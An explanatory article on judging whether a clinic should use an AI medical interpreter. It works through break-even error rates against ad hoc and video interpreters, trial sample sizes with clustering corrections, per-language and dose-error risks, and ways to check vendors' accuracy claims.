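Under the best-available-alternative standard, whether the clinic should use the AI can change during the day. At 10 a.m. the clinic can reach a professional interpreter by video, so it shouldn't use the AI. If no video interpreter is free at 7 p.m. and the patient can't wait, the alternative is to have her daughter interpret, and the AI is the better choice.

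### Replacing everyone, or only untrained interpreters

The vendor would probably prefer the clinic to use the AI at every visit. Whether this helps depends on how much of the interpreting untrained people do now. If *q* is their share of utterances, the clinic's current error rate, in errors per 100 utterances, is the mixed baseline

4.3*q* + 1.6(1 − *q*) = 1.6 + 2.7*q*

The AI improves on this only if 2.5 is less than 1.6 + 2.7*q*, which means

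*q* > (2.5 − 1.6) ÷ (4.3 − 1.6) = 0.9 ÷ 2.7 = one third

At this clinic *q* is 20%, so replacing everyone would do harm:

| Who interprets | Consequential errors a month |
|---|---|
| Video for 8,000 utterances, ad hoc for 2,000 (now) | 128 + 86 = 214 |
| AI for all 10,000 | 250 |
| Video for 8,000, AI for 2,000 | 128 + 50 = 178 |
| Video for all 10,000 | 160 |

Using the AI only in place of ad hoc interpreters prevents 36 errors a month, or 1.8 for every 100 utterances it takes over. This use is better even at a clinic above the break-even point, because every 100 utterances the AI takes over from video professionals add 0.9 errors. Using video professionals for all visits would prevent 54 errors a month, so the clinic should find out why its staff use relatives before it buys anything.

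The break-even point is a share of utterances, but most clinics count visits. In the California recordings, visits with ad hoc interpreters averaged 118 utterances and visits by video averaged 83. At those lengths, ad hoc interpreters handle a third of the utterances when they work at about 26% of visits. A manager who counted visits could wrongly conclude that the clinic was below the break-even point.

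In emergency departments, untrained people may interpret so often that replacing every interpreter with this AI would reduce errors. Li, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Professional Interpreter Use in Emergency Departments*, pooled 28 studies from English-speaking countries and found that professionals interpreted at 29% of the encounters that needed an interpreter, and at 33% of those in the United States. If untrained people interpreted at all the other American encounters, they would do about two thirds of the interpreting, well above the share at which the switch would start to reduce errors. But some of those patients had no interpreter, and there is no error rate for them in the California recordings.

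An average is also a poor guide to a particular department. Li and colleagues estimate that professionals' share in a new study could be anywhere from 0% to 79%. At 79%, untrained people would interpret at no more than 21% of encounters, probably too few for full replacement to help. Professionals were more common at children's visits (49%) than at adults' (16%). In a few studies that followed patients through their stay, staff used professionals more during doctors' and nurses' assessments than at triage or registration. One visit can therefore involve both kinds of interpreter, so a department that wants to know its own *q* should log who interprets at each stage.

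### How many utterances a trial needs

The vendor's 2.5% may be uncertain. If it comes from 5 consequential errors in 200 utterances, the true rate could be from about 0.8% to 5.7%, so the AI could be nearly as good as professionals in the room or worse than relatives.

The human rates are uncertain too. The video rate comes from 31 errors, and even if these occurred independently, the true rate could be between about 1.1% and 2.4%. Across that range, the break-even formula gives answers between about 5% and just over 40%, compared with the original one third.

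To settle the matter, the clinic could run its own trial. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the standard formula for comparing two percentages. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with a two-sided 5% test, each side needs

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With 2.5% for the AI and 1.6% for video professionals, this is

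7.85 × (0.0244 + 0.0157) ÷ 0.009² ≈ 3,900 utterances

The number of utterances the clinic needs is sensitive to small changes in the error rates. If it uses the video interpreters' rate from the reconstructed counts, it would need about 4,900 utterances per group to distinguish the AI from video interpreters. It would need only about 1,600 per group to distinguish the AI from ad hoc interpreters, because the gap in error rates is twice as large.

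At the California average of 92 utterances per visit, 3,900 utterances would fill about 42 visits. But Gan warns that such formulas assume independent observations, which utterances from the same visit are not. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the usual correction, which is to multiply the sample size by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

Here *m* is the number of utterances per visit and ρ is the correlation between utterances in the same visit. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most such correlations between 0.00 and 0.20. With 92 utterances per visit, a correlation of 0.20 would multiply the sample by 19.

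We can make a rough guess at the design effect for interpreting from the seven ad hoc visits that Flores and colleagues published in 2003. If consequential errors occurred independently and at the same rate in every visit, the variance in errors per visit would be about equal to the mean. If we exclude the visit with the 11-year-old, the variance is 20 and the mean is 13, a ratio of about 1.5. If we include it, the variance is 202 and the mean is 18, a ratio of about 11.

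| Design effect | Utterances on each side | Visits on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent utterances) | 3,900 | about 42 |
| 1.5 (2003 visits without the child) | about 6,000 | about 65 |
| 11 (2003 visits with the child) | about 43,000 | about 470 |

Seven visits are too few for a reliable estimate, and differences in their length exaggerate the ratios. Still, one very bad interpreter in the human group could lengthen the trial from a few weeks to most of a year. Recording which interpreter worked at each visit would at least let the clinic see when this has happened.

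AI results cluster as well. When Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, accounted for this on a reading test where many questions concern the same passage, the standard error of language models' scores tripled. The test would therefore need about nine times as many questions to be as precise as it had seemed. On a set of maths problems that appear in several languages, the standard error nearly doubled. A trial that uses the same few sentences in six languages, as Feinberg and colleagues' did, has the same weakness.

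The clinic can save work by having the AI and the interpreters handle the same utterances and comparing their results on each one, which Miller also recommends. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the 3,900 falls to about 2,750. If the AI makes mistakes on utterances that people find easy, the correlation could be close to zero and the saving would disappear. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can simulate such cases before the clinic records any visits.

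### Rarer languages and a repeated dose error

So far the AI has had one error rate for all languages. In the trial by Feinberg and colleagues, Google Translate got three times as large a share of segments clinically wrong in the four less common languages as in Spanish and Vietnamese. Suppose this AI has the same ratio, and a fifth of the utterances behind its 2.5% were in less common languages. If *x* is its rate in the common languages, then

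0.8*x* + 0.2 × 3*x* = 2.5

so *x* is about 1.8%, and the rate in the less common languages is about 5.4%.

Both verdicts now change. In Spanish, the AI is nearly as good as professionals interpreting by video, and the break-even point falls from a third to about 7%. In Burmese, an AI with an error rate of 5.4% does worse than ad hoc interpreters, whose rate is 4.3%, so using it in place of relatives would add about 1.1 errors per 100 utterances. The Burmese result is uncertain because the 4.3% was measured with Spanish-speaking patients, and relatives who interpret Burmese may do better or worse.

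The clinic therefore needs a separate result for each language, like those that Martos and colleagues published for written translation. Large trials may not provide the missing results. For example, the Monash Health trial that Lagonsin describes starts with ten commonly spoken languages.

An error rate also treats every consequential error as equally bad. When the AI takes over the 2,000 ad hoc utterances, it makes 50 errors a month and the relatives would have made 86. Suppose two of the 50 are the same mistake, and the AI says "every four hours" whenever a doctor prescribes a certain painkiller every six. If each dose error does *w* times as much harm as an ordinary error, and relatives make none of them, the AI does more harm overall when

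48 + 2*w* > 86

or when *w* is above 19. An overdose that damages a patient's liver could easily be that much worse than a slightly wrong account of a symptom.

Relatives get doses wrong too, but the AI's errors are correlated, so it would repeat this one until somebody noticed. Checking the instruction with a second app might not help, because both apps may give the same translation. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation*, Google Translate and UD Talk gave identical output for 87% of utterances, while either one matched ChatGPT's output for only about 5%.

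Feinberg and colleagues recommend teach-back, in which the patient repeats the instruction in their own words. A patient who had heard "four hours" would repeat that, and the doctor would catch the mistake if the AI interpreted the reply correctly.

### The claim in full

After all this, the clinic could make the following claim about its AI interpreter:

> In Spanish primary care visits, the March version of this AI made consequential errors in 2.5% of utterances. The rate was about 4.3% for untrained relatives and staff, and about 1.6% for professionals who had taken a 40-hour course and worked by video. A consequential error is one that two internists rate as moderately or highly significant. The human rates come from 27 visits to one Californian clinic in 2005, and different judges scored the AI. We use the AI only when our staff have tried and failed to reach a professional.

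A vendor would be most tempted to leave out the comparison with video professionals. Without it, a manager could reasonably think the AI was suitable for every visit. If the clinic ran its own trial, it could replace the human rates and drop the warning about different judges.

### Checking someone else's claim

These questions cover most of what can go wrong:

- Who were the people, how many took part, and what training did they have?
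- Which version of the AI did the researchers test, and when?
- What counted as a consequential error, and did the judges know which side had made it?
- What did the researchers divide the errors by, and did they publish the counts?
- Did both sides interpret the same speech, with the tools and the chances to ask questions that they would have at work?
- Is there a separate result for each language and for each direction of the conversation?
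- If the claim is "as good as", how large a shortfall did the researchers allow, and when did they decide on it?
- Who would interpret for these patients if the clinic didn't use the AI?

A broad label that doesn't give the number of people or their training is a sign of **an unnamed comparator**. Boostlingo, for example, compared its products with "a leading commercial system". Heldenberg makes a larger claim for the company Heldenberg runs in *No Barrier AI Outperforms Traditional Medical Interpreters in First Study*. The "traditional medical interpreters" were phone interpreters from two unnamed agencies. They and the AI interpreted 91 sentences between English and Spanish, and two certified interpreters scored the results blind. The AI made 64 errors, while the interpreters from the two agencies made 135 and 187.

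The blind scoring is a strength, but Heldenberg doesn't say how many interpreters took part, how much training they had or whether they could ask for a sentence again. The error counts also combine all kinds of error. Half of the AI's lead over the better agency came from omissions (17 against 53). The AI made nearly as many substitutions as that agency (28 against 32), and the California internists rated substitutions as consequential more often than any other kind of error. The headline figure of 25.3% higher accuracy doesn't follow from the published scores, since the AI's 6.38 on a seven-point scale is 21% above the agencies' average of 5.26.

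**A share presented as a rate** usually comes with the words "of errors" and no count of the work done. The vendor in this example could say that only 5% of its AI's errors are consequential, compared with 7% for professionals by video. This would be true if the AI made some error in half of all utterances, since 0.50 × 0.05 is 2.5%. Even careful sources can use misleading wording. *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes* calls the 2% from Flores's 2012 study a "proportion of errors committed", which readers could easily take to mean that well-trained interpreters got 2% of utterances wrong.

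**Baselines from people without their usual tools** are harder to spot because reports often don't describe how the test worked. Of the 49 human baselines that Kang and colleagues found in reports on image tests, only one included a screen resolution. In the California visits, professional interpreters asked a clarifying question in 12% of utterances when working by video and 10% when in the room. They couldn't have asked these questions in a test on recordings. If one in ten of the video interpreters' questions had become a consequential error as a result, their error rate would have risen from 1.6% to 2.8%, and the AI would have beaten them.

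Readers can recognize **a margin chosen afterwards** when it appears in the results but in no dated document from before the trial. Suppose the clinic's trial has 3,900 independent utterances for each side and finds error rates of exactly 2.5% for the AI and 1.6% for the professionals. The AI's shortfall is 0.9 percentage points, with an upper bound of about 1.4. The AI fails with a margin of 1 point but passes with a margin of 1.5, although a shortfall of 1.5 points would nearly double the professionals' error rate.

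Readers of medical trials can seldom check when researchers chose the margin. *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Reinaud, Mavoungou and colleagues, 2025) covers 327 non-inferiority trials that first appeared in the US trial registry in 2022 and early 2023. Only 30 stated their margin at registration, and only 6 of those justified it. In an older group of trials, 3% gave the margin at registration, while 94% of the resulting papers gave one. A missing entry doesn't prove that anyone moved the margin, since the trial's protocol may record it. In the five older trials that gave a margin both at registration and in the paper, the two figures matched. Reinaud and colleagues want registries to make the margin a compulsory field. A clinic can already register its own margin, and the reason for it, before it records the first visit.
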